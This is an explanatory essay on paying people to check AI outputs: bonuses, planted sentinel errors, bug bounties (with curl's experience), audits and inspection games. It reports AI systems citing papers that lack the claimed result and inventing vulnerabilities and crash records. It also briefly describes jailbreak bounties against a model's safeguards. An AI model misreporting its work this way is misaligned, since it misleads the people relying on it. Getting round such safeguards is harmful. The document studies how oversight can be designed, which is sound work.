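Money could counteract these tendencies, but the most obvious way to pay becomes more expensive as AI improves. Suppose a company pays a reviewer a bonus B whenever the final output is correct. A careful check costs the reviewer k in time and effort and raises the chance of catching a defect by Δ. The check changes the result only if the output is defective, which has a probability of p, so it raises the expected bonus by B × p × Δ. The reviewer gains from checking only if

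B ≥ k / (pΔ).

With k = $5 and Δ = 0.8, the smallest sufficient bonus is:

| Outputs under review | Base rate (p) | Bonus per correct output |
|---|---|---|
| The team's ranked queue | 24% | $26 |
| Outputs from a weak AI system | 10% | $62.50 |
| All of the team's outputs | 2% | $312.50 |
| The team's unread outputs | 0.84% | $744 |
| Outputs from a much better AI system | 0.1% | $6,250 |

The company has to pay this bonus on almost every output, because almost every output is correct whether or not anyone checks it. If 0.1% of outputs contain errors, it would pay $6,250 per output to motivate $5 of effort.

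Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company might respond by delaying its use of AI, relying on AI entirely and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Oversight costs less if the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can concentrate on the weak ones. Ranking outputs by risk has a similar effect, which is why the bonus in the table is much smaller for the ranked queue.

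Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e, catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors and bears a cost c(e). If the company pays R for each correct output, the reviewer increases effort until

p × R × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the extra detection and extra cost from a little more effort. This is the formula above for gradual changes in effort, with c′ in place of k and q′ in place of Δ. The required payment therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks do not solve the problem. Nor do ordinary test questions with known answers, if the AI gets them right as often as it does other tasks, because a reviewer who accepts everything still scores well.

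Yin and colleagues also consider more complicated rules, such as a bonus for high overall accuracy. They prove that if payment rises with the number of correct outputs, a risk-neutral reviewer's pay must grow at least as fast as log(1/p). However, their proof requires one rule to work at every base rate, and a company that knows its base rate can avoid the increase. Suppose p = 0.1% and the company pays $11,100 for each defect-free batch of 1,000 outputs. The chance of a defect-free batch is 37% if the reviewer checks nothing and 82% if the reviewer checks everything. Checking everything therefore raises the reviewer's expected pay by about $5,000, enough to cover the effort, and the average payment is only about $9 per output. But the company would have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, which is what it needed the reviewer for.

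The employer could also pay reviewers for each defect they find. Each payment would still have to be $6,250 at p = 0.1%, but reviewers would earn it so rarely that the average cost would be only $5 per output. A careful reviewer would check 1,250 outputs on average between payments, and few employees would accept such an irregular income.

### Paying for sentinels

A *sentinel task* is an output with a known error that the company places among real work. Suppose a share ρ of the outputs a reviewer sees are sentinels, and the company pays a bonus b for each one the reviewer catches. Reviewers know the share and the bonus but not which outputs are sentinels. A careful check then raises expected pay by b × ρ × Δ, so the bonus has to be at least

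b = k / (ρΔ).

The sentinel rate ρ replaces the base rate p, so the bonus no longer depends on how good the AI is. If 5% of outputs are sentinels, the bonus is 5 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $125. Careful reviewers earn it on 4% of outputs, which costs the company $5 per output on average.

The average cost is $5 at any sentinel rate. With 1% sentinels, the bonus is $625, and few reviews go to fake work, but reviewers wait a long time between bonuses. With 20%, the bonus falls to about $31, but a fifth of the reviews are of fake work. Yin and colleagues prove the general version, in which the reviewer's best effort satisfies

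ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e),

where μ(b) is how much the reviewer values the bonus. For a risk-averse person, $625 is worth less than five times as much as $125, which favours more sentinels and smaller bonuses.

In the model, reviewers either correct an AI error or accept the output, and never reject good work. In a real review, someone could cheat by rejecting everything and collecting every bonus. The team should pay the bonus only when the reviewer identifies the actual error, and include some outputs it knows to be sound to measure false alarms.

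### Simulations and a field experiment

Yin and colleagues ran experiments in which simulated workers labelled data for statistical estimates. The method combined sentinel bonuses with a rule for choosing the most informative items. It matched the precision of the comparison methods for about 80% less money on a survey of political opinion and 70% less on protein data. On the survey, it still gave more precise estimates when the workers put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the designers expected. The savings depend on real people responding to bonuses roughly as modelled, which these experiments could not test.

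Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. A third of the images were test images with known answers, and users received feedback and competed for prizes of up to $30 based only on those. Of the remaining images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test images did too, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the remaining images. When the share in the test images was 50%, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The mix of test images can therefore change how people judge real work. The experiment does not show the effect of adding test images or offering prizes, because every group had both.

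The researchers also used known answers to correct people's judgements afterwards. When 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous, a majority vote of nine users missed 28% of cancerous cells. Other users gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and the researchers rescaled these to match the known answers, first for each person and then for the average of nine people. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A team that asks reviewers how likely a defect is could use its sentinels to rescale their answers in the same way.

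A sentinel rate high enough to motivate reviewers may be too low to keep them alert. With 5% sentinels, about 6% of the outputs in the team's random sample would be defective, and the students missed half of the cancerous cells even at a prevalence of 10%. An easier way to raise the share of defective outputs is to mix the random sample into the ranked queue. If reviewers receive 450 ranked and 50 random outputs, with no labels showing which are which, more than a fifth of what they see will be defective. This works only if they cannot easily tell the two kinds apart.

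### Building, hiding and removing sentinels

Airport security provides a precedent. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, and the software tells screeners afterwards that the threat was artificial. A team can do something similar with AI outputs:

1. **Collect past mistakes.** Errors that an AI system really made are the most realistic sentinels. The supply is limited, though, and includes only errors that somebody caught.
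2. **Alter sound outputs.** A team can make as many of these as it needs, for example by changing a figure in a report. The change has to be large enough that a careful reviewer would object, but not obvious at a glance.
3. **Hide them.** Sentinels should have ordinary authors, dates and lengths, and reviewers should not be able to open the list. Giving each reviewer different sentinels stops colleagues from warning each other.
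4. **Block their release.** The release system must stop every sentinel even if a reviewer approves it. Otherwise, the team will have put a defect into its own product. It should test this block before it uses the first sentinel.
5. **Tell the reviewer.** Feedback right after the decision helps people learn, and stops them from spending time on a repair.

The team also has to exclude sentinels from its defect statistics and the risk score's training data. Otherwise, with 25 sentinels among 500 reviews, reviewers would add about 20 artificial defects a week to the 90 or so real ones.

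Detection rates mean little unless the team knows how hard its sentinels are to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers, at levels from subtle to blatant. The strongest AI reviewers caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. A team can grade its sentinels the same way and report a separate detection rate for each level.

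Sentinels should also resemble the defects that reach human reviewers. If an AI checker screens outputs first, the team should run its sentinels through that checker and discard any it catches. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that AI judges of clinical notes are especially poor at noticing omissions, whereas the physicians in the 2025 experiment missed omissions and factual errors about equally often. Many of the defects that get past an AI checker may therefore be omissions, so some sentinels should be omissions too.

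Estimating one person's detection rate takes a long time. If a reviewer catches 32 of 40 sentinels, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. If ten people each do 50 reviews a week and 5% of those are sentinels, each person sees 40 sentinels in 16 weeks. The whole team sees 400 in that time, enough to estimate its average detection rate to within about 4 percentage points. Managers can use monthly results to follow the team, but a monthly ranking of individual reviewers would mostly reflect luck.

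### Which workers respond to rewards

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs the benefit of success against the loss from failure and the effort involved. The company usually has more at stake, so delegating without checking can be best for the worker and bad for the company. Among workers who are fast at doing the task by hand, a slight drop in checking ability can change the best choice from delegating and checking carefully to doing the task by hand. Among slower workers, checking decreases gradually with checking ability, until they delegate without checking at all.

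The researchers then add a reward for visible checking effort. In their numerical example, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks, and the reward covers 20% of the cost of checking. The table applies their formulas to a worker who is moderately efficient at doing the task by hand (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Checking ability (0 to 1) | AI errors caught without reward | AI errors caught with reward |
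|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.18 | 0.4% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 23% | 31% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 62% |

The reward has the largest effect on people who are close to the point where checking becomes worthwhile. It has no effect on the worst checkers, who still gain nothing from checking, and little effect on the best, who check anyway. Training may work better for the worst checkers. Huang and colleagues find that, when both kinds of training cost the same, improving a worker's checking ability is usually a cheaper way to meet the company's standard than making the worker faster at doing the task by hand.

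An AI success rate of 65% is far below the 98% in the running example. At 98%, with everything else unchanged, nobody in the model checks without a reward, and even the best checker in the table needs one that covers more than 68% of the cost, so the incentive to check collapses in this model too. Unlike sentinel bonuses, a reward for visible effort can also be earned by opening every file and scrolling to the end without thinking about what is there.

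Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's parameters from data on clinicians who diagnosed patients with and without AI. One clinician got all 14 diagnoses right in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 14 cases. According to the model, this clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence for the model.

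### When sentinels are worth using

Sentinels take reviews away from real work. If the team gives 25 of its 500 ranked reviews to sentinels, it loses at most about 5 of the 96 defects it removes each week. To make up for this, the detection rate would have to rise from 80% to about 84%. If reviewers had become careless and were catching only 60%, they would be removing 72 defects a week. Sentinels that brought the rate back to 80% would raise this to at least 91. The bonuses would cost another $2,500 a week, a tenth of what the team spends on reviews at $50 each. But in one case that Yin and colleagues solve, the best design spends as much on bonuses as on base pay.

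Reviewers may also learn to recognise sentinels. Their effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking output is a sentinel. Suppose they recognise 60% of sentinels at a glance. The chance that any other output is a sentinel then falls from 5% to about 2%, so the bonus has to rise from $125 to about $303. Reviewers also collect this bonus on the obvious sentinels without effort, which raises the average cost from $5 to about $14 per output. The incentive disappears completely only if reviewers can identify every sentinel. In a simulation where workers underestimated the sentinel rate by a fifth, the method of Yin and colleagues did somewhat worse but still outperformed the alternatives.

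The more serious problem is that reviewers may become good at finding planted errors and overlook other kinds. New types of sentinel help, but a team can plant only errors that it has thought of. It should therefore also measure how many natural defects reviewers catch, by having a second person review some of the same outputs without seeing the first person's decisions. If the second reviewer finds 50 defects and the first found 30 of those, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 60%, even if that reviewer catches 80% of sentinels. The true rate could be lower, because some defects are hard for both reviewers to see. The team should use 60%, not 80%, when it calculates an upper bound on the defect rate of unread outputs.

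## Bounties for finding errors

A *bounty* is a payment that a company promises to anyone who reports a valid error. Sentinels work because the company picks the reviewers and controls what they see, but a bounty is open to strangers, who decide what to examine and for how long.

### Paying per error or per hour

A company that pays reviewers by the hour knows who is checking and for how long. With a bounty, it doesn't need to know who the right expert is, and it pays no reward if nobody finds anything. But it doesn't learn how thoroughly anyone looked, because people search where they expect to find errors and don't usually report which parts they skipped.

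A bounty therefore suits outputs that many people can see and whose errors a reporter can prove, such as released software. Hourly pay is better for confidential work, decisions with a deadline, and outputs that need a verdict even if they are sound.

Suppose the team in the example offers customers $500 for each defect they report in a released output, and spends another $1,000 on judging reports for every valid one it receives. The table compares this bounty with reviews that cost $50 each.

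| Method | Cost per defect found |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the riskiest 500 outputs | $260 |
| Bounty | $1,500 |
| Reviewing random outputs from the other 9,500 | $7,440 |

The bounty is a poor substitute for the ranked queue, but it is a much cheaper way to find defects that the ranking missed. Its main drawback is that customers see outputs only after release, so a defect may do harm before anyone reports it.

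### Setting the rules

The company first has to decide which outputs the bounty covers. The bounty program for Ethereum, a blockchain network, excludes reports about anything its page doesn't list. A narrow scope keeps costs down, but it leaves no reward for finding an error that nobody thought to list.

A bounty also has to define an error. In November 2026, an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) to curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet. The curl team, led by Stenberg, judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. Under a bounty for vulnerabilities, 11% of these reports would have been valid, compared with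 91% under a bounty for any bug.

Many programmes require a reporter to demonstrate the error. Ethereum asks for a working attack, and GitHub tells researchers to prepare one before they submit. For a financial report, the equivalent would be the wrong figure next to its source, and for a proof, a counterexample to the false step. This rule moves work from the judge to the reporter, but AI has made that work easier. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that a demonstration used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration also can't show that the error matters. For example, AI models often trigger curl bugs with combinations of options that no real application would use.

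Most bounties pay more for serious errors, which gives reporters a reason to exaggerate. Stenberg, the founder of curl, writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem. The company running the bounty should therefore set the severity itself and publish past decisions so that reporters know what to expect.

Duplicate reports have become more common because many people run the same AI tools. Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report an error. This limits spending, but someone still has to read each duplicate to recognise it, and reporters who fear being second have less time to check their claims.

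Whoever judges error reports should not save money by rejecting them. At curl, maintainers judged the reports, but for many years an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards. People who report errors also need somewhere to appeal. The CVE programme, which assigns public identification numbers to known vulnerabilities, has an appeals process through which another organisation can assign a number if curl denies one to a real vulnerability. Stenberg says this is why curl cannot simply dismiss all minor vulnerabilities.

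Publishing reports lets outsiders check the judge's decisions and helps reporters avoid duplicates, but it also exposes flaws to attackers before users have the fix. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity problems in public and has kept only reports at the two highest severity levels private. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below those two levels.

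### The cost of judging reports

*Triage* is the work of deciding which reports are valid. If a company receives 100 reports, of which 5 are valid, and it costs $50 to judge each one, triage costs $5,000, or $1,000 per valid error. In general,

cost per valid error = reward + cost of judging one report / share of reports that are valid.

With a $500 reward, the total is $1,500, two-thirds of it for triage. Cutting the reward to $100 would still leave a total of $1,100, provided the mix of reports stayed the same. Raising the share of valid reports from 5% to 20%, with the reward still at $500, would reduce the total from $1,500 to $750.

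Better reports can take longer to judge, because a judge can often dismiss nonsense quickly but has to investigate a plausible claim. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk, Stenberg (2026) says that assessing a curl report takes hours to days, and that higher-quality reports take longer. If 15% of reports are valid but each report takes four hours to assess at $100 an hour, triage costs about $2,700 per valid error, which is more than in the first example, where only 5% were valid.

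### Refundable deposits

A deposit makes reporters pay for some of the triage they cause. The reporter hands over an amount D and gets it back if the report is valid. If the reward is R and the report has a probability v of being valid, submitting it pays only if

v × R > (1 − v) × D.

If the reward is $500 and a report has a 1% chance of being valid, the expected reward is $5 and the expected loss is 0.99 × D, where D is the deposit forfeited if the report is invalid. A deposit above about $5 therefore makes the report unprofitable. Without a deposit, the reporter would profit from sending it if it cost less than $5 to write, and an AI system can write a report for much less.

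The same condition gives the lowest chance of success at which a report is worth sending, D / (R + D).

| Deposit (reward $500) | Lowest worthwhile chance of being valid |
|---|---|
| $5 | 1% |
| $25 | 4.8% |
| $100 | 17% |
| $500 | 50% |

Suppose that 90 of the 100 reports have a 1% chance of being valid and the other 10 have a 41% chance, so that 5 are valid on average. A $10 deposit deters the 90 and leaves the 10. The cost of triage falls from $5,000 to $500, or from $1,000 to about $120 per valid report. The company loses about one valid report from the 90. This calculation assumes that reporters know their chances. Someone who trusts a chatbot's claim to have found a critical flaw will pay the deposit, at least the first time.

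Bounty platforms already charge deposits or fees for reports. Code4rena's *Bounties* requires a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital token worth about $25, for each report. The platform refunds the deposit if the report is valid or describes a real problem that the owner decides not to fix, and keeps it if the report is invalid. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a milder rule, under which reporters lose the deposit only for spam, low-effort reports or abuse of the system. This protects people who make honest mistakes, but a judge has to decide how much effort went into a report, which is difficult when AI can make careless work look thorough. Ethereum charges a nonrefundable fee. A small fee deters nearly the same reports as an equal deposit and avoids arguments about refunds, but people with valid reports have to pay it too.

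Deposits wrongly exclude people who don't have the money or can't risk it, and $25 is a large sum in many countries. Code4rena also requires a cryptocurrency wallet, which an accountant or nurse who notices an error in an AI-written report is unlikely to have. Deposits also exclude people who have a reasonable suspicion but can't prove it. Suppose a customer sees a 1% chance of a defect that would do $100,000 of harm. Their report would cost $50 to judge and could prevent $1,000 of expected harm, but with a $10 deposit and a $500 reward, the customer would lose money on average by sending it. Larger rewards for serious defects reduce this problem, as does a second, free channel with a strict limit on how many reports each person can send.

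When a project pays no rewards, a deposit puts volunteers' money at risk without offering them any in return. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl partly because it would keep out some people with real findings, and partly because international payments and refunds would create more work. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl instead uses a limit for code contributions, where each person can have only two proposed changes open at once.

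### Why curl stopped paying

Curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* reports 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. The Stack found only $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile, probably because the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rest.

For years, more than 15% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, while the number of reports more than doubled. If each report cost $50 to judge, the cost of triage per confirmed vulnerability would have risen from at most $330 to over $1,000, nearly as much as the average reward. Many of the reports described problems that AI had made up. In his talk, Stenberg shows one that named a function that did not exist and included a made-up record of the crash.

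He tried smaller remedies first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, curl added a form that asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

| Date (2026) | Change | Reports |
|---|---|---|
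| 31 January | Ended rewards and moved reports from HackerOne to GitHub | Fell substantially in February |
| 1 March | Returned to HackerOne without rewards | About twice the 2025 rate by April |
| 1 July to 3 August | Accepted no vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support | Resumed in August |
| 26 October | Moved minor vulnerabilities into public view | About 10 a day in the preceding week |

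The return to HackerOne coincided with a large improvement in the quality of reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that 15% to 16% of reports in April were confirmed vulnerabilities, similar to the level before the decline, and that almost every reporter was now using AI. The improvement may not have come from ending the rewards and driving away the people who sent junk. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone on social media asked what curl had changed.

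Figures from HackerOne showed no meaningful increase over the same year at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid. This casts doubt on Stenberg's suspicion that rewards explained much of the junk. Curl may have attracted more because it is so well known. The drop in February is also hard to interpret because curl stopped paying and changed platforms at the same time.

Ending the rewards did not stop people from finding vulnerabilities. By the middle of one release cycle that spring, curl had confirmed twelve, already a record for a single release, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*. He was spending nearly all of his time on reports, and his wife had become worried about his working hours. The July break described in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) was a rest for the maintainers, and Stenberg did not expect the flood of reports to end. By 2026 AI had made searching for vulnerabilities so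 easy that many people did it without pay, and curl lacked people to judge the reports and repair the code.

### How other bounties changed in 2026

HackerOne reached the same conclusion about the Internet Bug Bounty and stopped accepting new submissions because AI was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The program had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* relays the split of its payments, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to repairs. The pause ended rewards at Node.js, which has no budget of its own for them. The project still accepts reports, but an announcement alongside its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* sets a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of a reporter's record. Reporters pay nothing to meet this requirement,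 but it can exclude newcomers, much as a deposit excludes people who can't afford it.

Google kept paying bounties but changed the amounts. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the top reward for one kind of attack on its Pixel phones rose to $1.5 million, while rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser fell. Google now gives priority to categories that AI tools find difficult. This makes sense if Google wants to pay for searches that wouldn't otherwise happen, since a high reward for a flaw that is easy to find mostly attracts duplicate reports.

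Published payments give some idea of what valid findings cost. Google paid $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, according to TechRadar. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists payments at live events, where invited researchers search together for a few days. An event in Sunnyvale produced 130 reports for $1.6 million, about $12,300 each, and one in Las Vegas produced 77 for $380,000, about $4,900 each. These averages exclude the cost of the staff who judged the reports and don't measure the harm that the findings prevented, so they can't show whether the bounties were worth the money.

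### Paying experts to read proofs

The First Proof project, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems in mathematics, paid people to judge every output instead of offering rewards for errors. In its first round, in February 2026, the organisers published ten problems, let anyone try them and left the community to discuss the answers. For the second round, they recruited 30 expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how the referees graded 39 proofs by four AI systems:

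1. The organisers replaced the name of each AI system with an animal name.
2. Two or three referees with expertise in the problem's field read each proof, during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June.
3. Each referee rated the proof as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.
4. The organisers combined the ratings into one verdict and published it with the referees' reports.

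An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone needing to check the fix. The threshold therefore depends on how much expert work remains, and a team could use the same rule for code or reports.

Two days each from 30 people comes to about a day and a half of expert time per proof. The referees received modest research funding, some of it donated by AI companies. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). This may be because, according to the referee reports, the AI systems often explained routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the result.

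A bounty would have suited First Proof poorly, because the goal was to find out which proofs were correct. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later turned 16 of the proofs into a test for AI checkers. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them and none in the other three. If referees had been paid per error, those who read these three would have earned nothing, although confirming a correct proof may take longer than finding one fatal mistake. Readers would also have avoided proofs that looked sound, and the organizers could not have told a correct proof from one nobody had read.

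In the third round, in October 2026, the organisers penalised AI systems for wrong proofs. Referees scored each proof from −1 to 1, and a system could decline a problem for a score of 0. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a correct one scores 1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. A deposit equal to the reward has the same threshold. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right, so referees had to read only two failed proofs from it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring makes the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the evaluation. ProofCouncil, the best system, got nine of the ten problems right.

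A company can also combine the two kinds of payment. ERROR, a programme that began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers a fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a published scientific paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs if they find serious errors. The fee makes it worthwhile to read a paper that may be sound, and the bonus gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. The authors must agree to the check, so the papers probably come from more careful researchers than average, and the share with errors will be a poor estimate of the share in published science as a whole.

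### What an unclaimed bounty means

If nobody claims a bounty, either the output has no serious errors or nobody capable looked hard enough. How much the company can learn from an unclaimed bounty depends on the reward, because the reward determines who searches.

Suppose a proof has a 20% chance of containing a serious error. A specialist would need ten hours, worth $1,000, to check it and would find the error, if there is one, half of the time. The expected reward from a bounty of R is 0.2 × 0.5 × R, so a specialist who cares only about money won't start for less than $10,000. A $500 bounty could go unclaimed for years without providing any evidence about whether the proof is correct.

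Attracting a second specialist takes a larger reward, because only the first to report the error gets paid. The table gives the smallest reward that makes the search worthwhile for each group, and the chance that the proof still contains an error if nobody reports one. It assumes that the specialists miss errors independently and are equally likely to be first.

| Specialists who search | Smallest reward | Chance of an error after silence |
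|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20% |
| 1 | $10,000 | 11% |
| 2 | $13,300 | 5.9% |
| 3 | $17,100 | 3.0% |
| 5 | $25,800 | 0.8% |

With five specialists, the company has a 19% chance of paying the reward, so the expected cost is $5,000. Hiring the same five people by the hour would also cost $5,000, and the company would know that they had done the work. In this example, a bounty saves no money if the company knows which specialists it needs. A bounty is cheaper only when it reaches people who can search at lower cost, or who search for reasons other than money. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, has long offered $2.56 for errors in his books, and many recipients have framed his cheques instead of cashing them.

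Like the bonuses for correct outputs, the reward has to rise as outputs improve. If the proof had only a 2% chance of containing an error, even one specialist would need a $100,000 reward to make checking it worthwhile. If a company keeps its reward fixed while its AI systems improve, it will see fewer claims, partly because there are fewer errors and partly because fewer people are looking for them.

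When many people search for an error and find nothing, that is less reassuring if they all used the same tools. Suppose an output has a 20% chance of containing an error, and a $500 bounty attracts 20 people who each run an AI checker with a 5% chance of finding it. If nobody finds an error and their misses are independent, the chance of an error falls to about 8%. If they all run the same checker and it always misses the same errors, the chance falls only to 19%.

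Curl's history shows that many flaws can remain in code even when reviewers report few or no new ones. Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, found one low-severity vulnerability in its first scan of the code, but other people soon reported many more. AISLE (2026), a security company, says that it sent curl 29 findings in August, after other AI systems had stopped reporting new vulnerabilities, and that 28 of them were valid. These figures come from the company's own press release, though Stenberg praises its work in that release. One flaw that AISLE found was 25 years old, so it had remained through more than six years of a paid bounty in some of the most closely examined code in the world.

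Anthropic's bounties for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should block, are easier to interpret because the company estimated how long people searched. In 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that would work on a whole set of forbidden questions, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding one. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version of the system to the public, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the second result doesn't prove that the first system had the same weakness. But 3,000 hours without a success was not enough to assume that the next group would fail.

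Anthropic paid $55,000 in the second challenge, or about $15 per hour of searching, far less than hiring that many testers would have cost. Most participants earned nothing, and their failed attempts were useful only because Anthropic had a record of them. A team can get some of the same benefit by asking people to register before they search and paying them a small fee for a short account of what they examined, even if they find no errors.

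## Audits, deposits and open challenges

A bounty pays people who find errors but costs the producer nothing. If producers lose money whenever someone finds a defect in their work, they have a reason to avoid defects in every output, including those nobody checks.

### When careless work stops paying

Suppose a contractor uses AI to produce the team's outputs and can save $20 on an output by skipping its own checks, which leaves a defect. The team audits a random share of outputs and charges a penalty for each defect it finds. Careless work doesn't pay if

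audit probability × detection rate × penalty > saving.

If audits cover 5% of the work and catch 80% of the careless work they check, a careless contractor has a 4% chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty must exceed $20 / 0.04 = $500.

| Audit rate | Audits per week | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,500 | $100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $250 |
| 5% | 500 | $500 |
| 1% | 100 | $2,500 |

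In the running example, 500 random reviews remove only about 8 defects a week. Used as audits, the same 500 reviews could deter careless work on all 10,000 outputs, provided the contractor cannot predict which ones the team will check. A ranked queue is easier to predict. If the team reviews the riskiest 450 outputs and 50 random others, a contractor who can tell that an output will fall outside the riskiest 450 faces only a 1 in 191 chance of an audit on it. The penalty would then have to exceed about $4,800 to deter careless work on that output.

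Skipping checks only sometimes leaves a defect. If skipping raises the chance of a defect from 2% to 12%, it raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.4 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $5,000 to deter skipping. Careful contractors would also pay this penalty occasionally, at an average of about $4 per output, and would probably add that to their prices.

### The inspection game

The calculation so far treats the audit rate as fixed, but auditors also respond to what they find. Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*. Suppose an audit costs the company $50 and each defect it catches saves the company $2,000. An audit is then worth doing only if the share of careless outputs is above

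audit cost / (detection rate × value of a catch) = 50 / (0.8 × 2,000) = 3.1%.

The contractor gains from careless work only if the audit rate is below

saving / (detection rate × penalty) = 20 / (0.8 × 500) = 5%.

If the contractor is always careful, the auditor has no reason to audit. Once the audits stop, the contractor gains by being careless, which makes audits worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the contractor is careless on 3.1% of outputs and the auditor checks 5%.

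| Penalty | Audit rate | Careless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5% | 3.1% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| $5,000 | 0.5% | 3.1% |

A larger penalty therefore lowers the audit rate but doesn't change how often the contractor is careless, a result known as the paradox of penalties. The contractor is careless just often enough to make audits worthwhile, which depends only on the auditor's costs and gains. Cheaper audits would reduce carelessness. Letting the auditor keep the $500 penalty would also reduce it, to 2.5%, but the auditor would then also profit from reporting defects that don't exist.

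*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but also deterred offenders more than predicted.

### A binding promise to audit

The paradox disappears if the company commits to auditing slightly more than 5% of outputs, whatever it finds. Careful work is then always the contractor's best choice. The audits will find no careless work, so each one will look like a waste of $50, and managers will be tempted to cut them. The company can make the commitment harder to break by writing the audit rate into the contract or paying an outside firm to draw and check the sample, though an outside auditor might collude with the contractor.

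Larger penalties are useful again under a binding promise. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that if the penalty rises, the company can lower its audit rate in proportion without changing anyone's incentives. With a $1,000 penalty, the team would need about 250 audits a week instead of 500, saving about $12,500. The proof assumes that audits are always right and that producers care only about their average earnings.

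Das and colleagues also study limited audit budgets. In their model, people report a fact about themselves, such as how much they own, and receive a payment based on the report. The same model can describe AI work. Suppose many small contractors supply the 10,000 outputs and receive $80 for an unchecked output or $100 for one they certify as checked. A contractor who falsely certifies an output gains $20. If an audit detects a false certificate 80% of the time and the penalty is $500, the company has to audit more than 5% of certificates to make false certification unprofitable.

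If contractors are honest and certify 2,000 outputs, a budget of 450 audits covers 22.5% of certificates, and nobody gains by lying. But if every contractor certifies everything, the same budget covers only 4.5%, and lying pays for all of them. Either situation can persist. Das and colleagues prove that below a certain budget, here 500 audits, no audit policy can rule out the second one. With perfect audits, the threshold is

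number of outputs × (highest payment − next highest payment) / penalty.

For imperfect audits, the penalty can be multiplied by the detection rate, which gives 10,000 × 20 / 400 = 500.

With capacity for 550 audits a week, the company could promise to check 5.5% of certificates no matter how many it receives. If everyone is honest, it will need only 110 audits and can use the capacity for the other 440 on different reviews, as long as it can switch back to audits when the number of certificates jumps. It doesn't need to audit outputs sold as unchecked, because nobody gains by understating how much they checked.

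### Penalties for an AI model

A fine can take money from a contractor or AI vendor, but not from a model. If the team runs its own AI systems, a fine would only move money within the company. Penalties change a model's behaviour only if developers use them in training.

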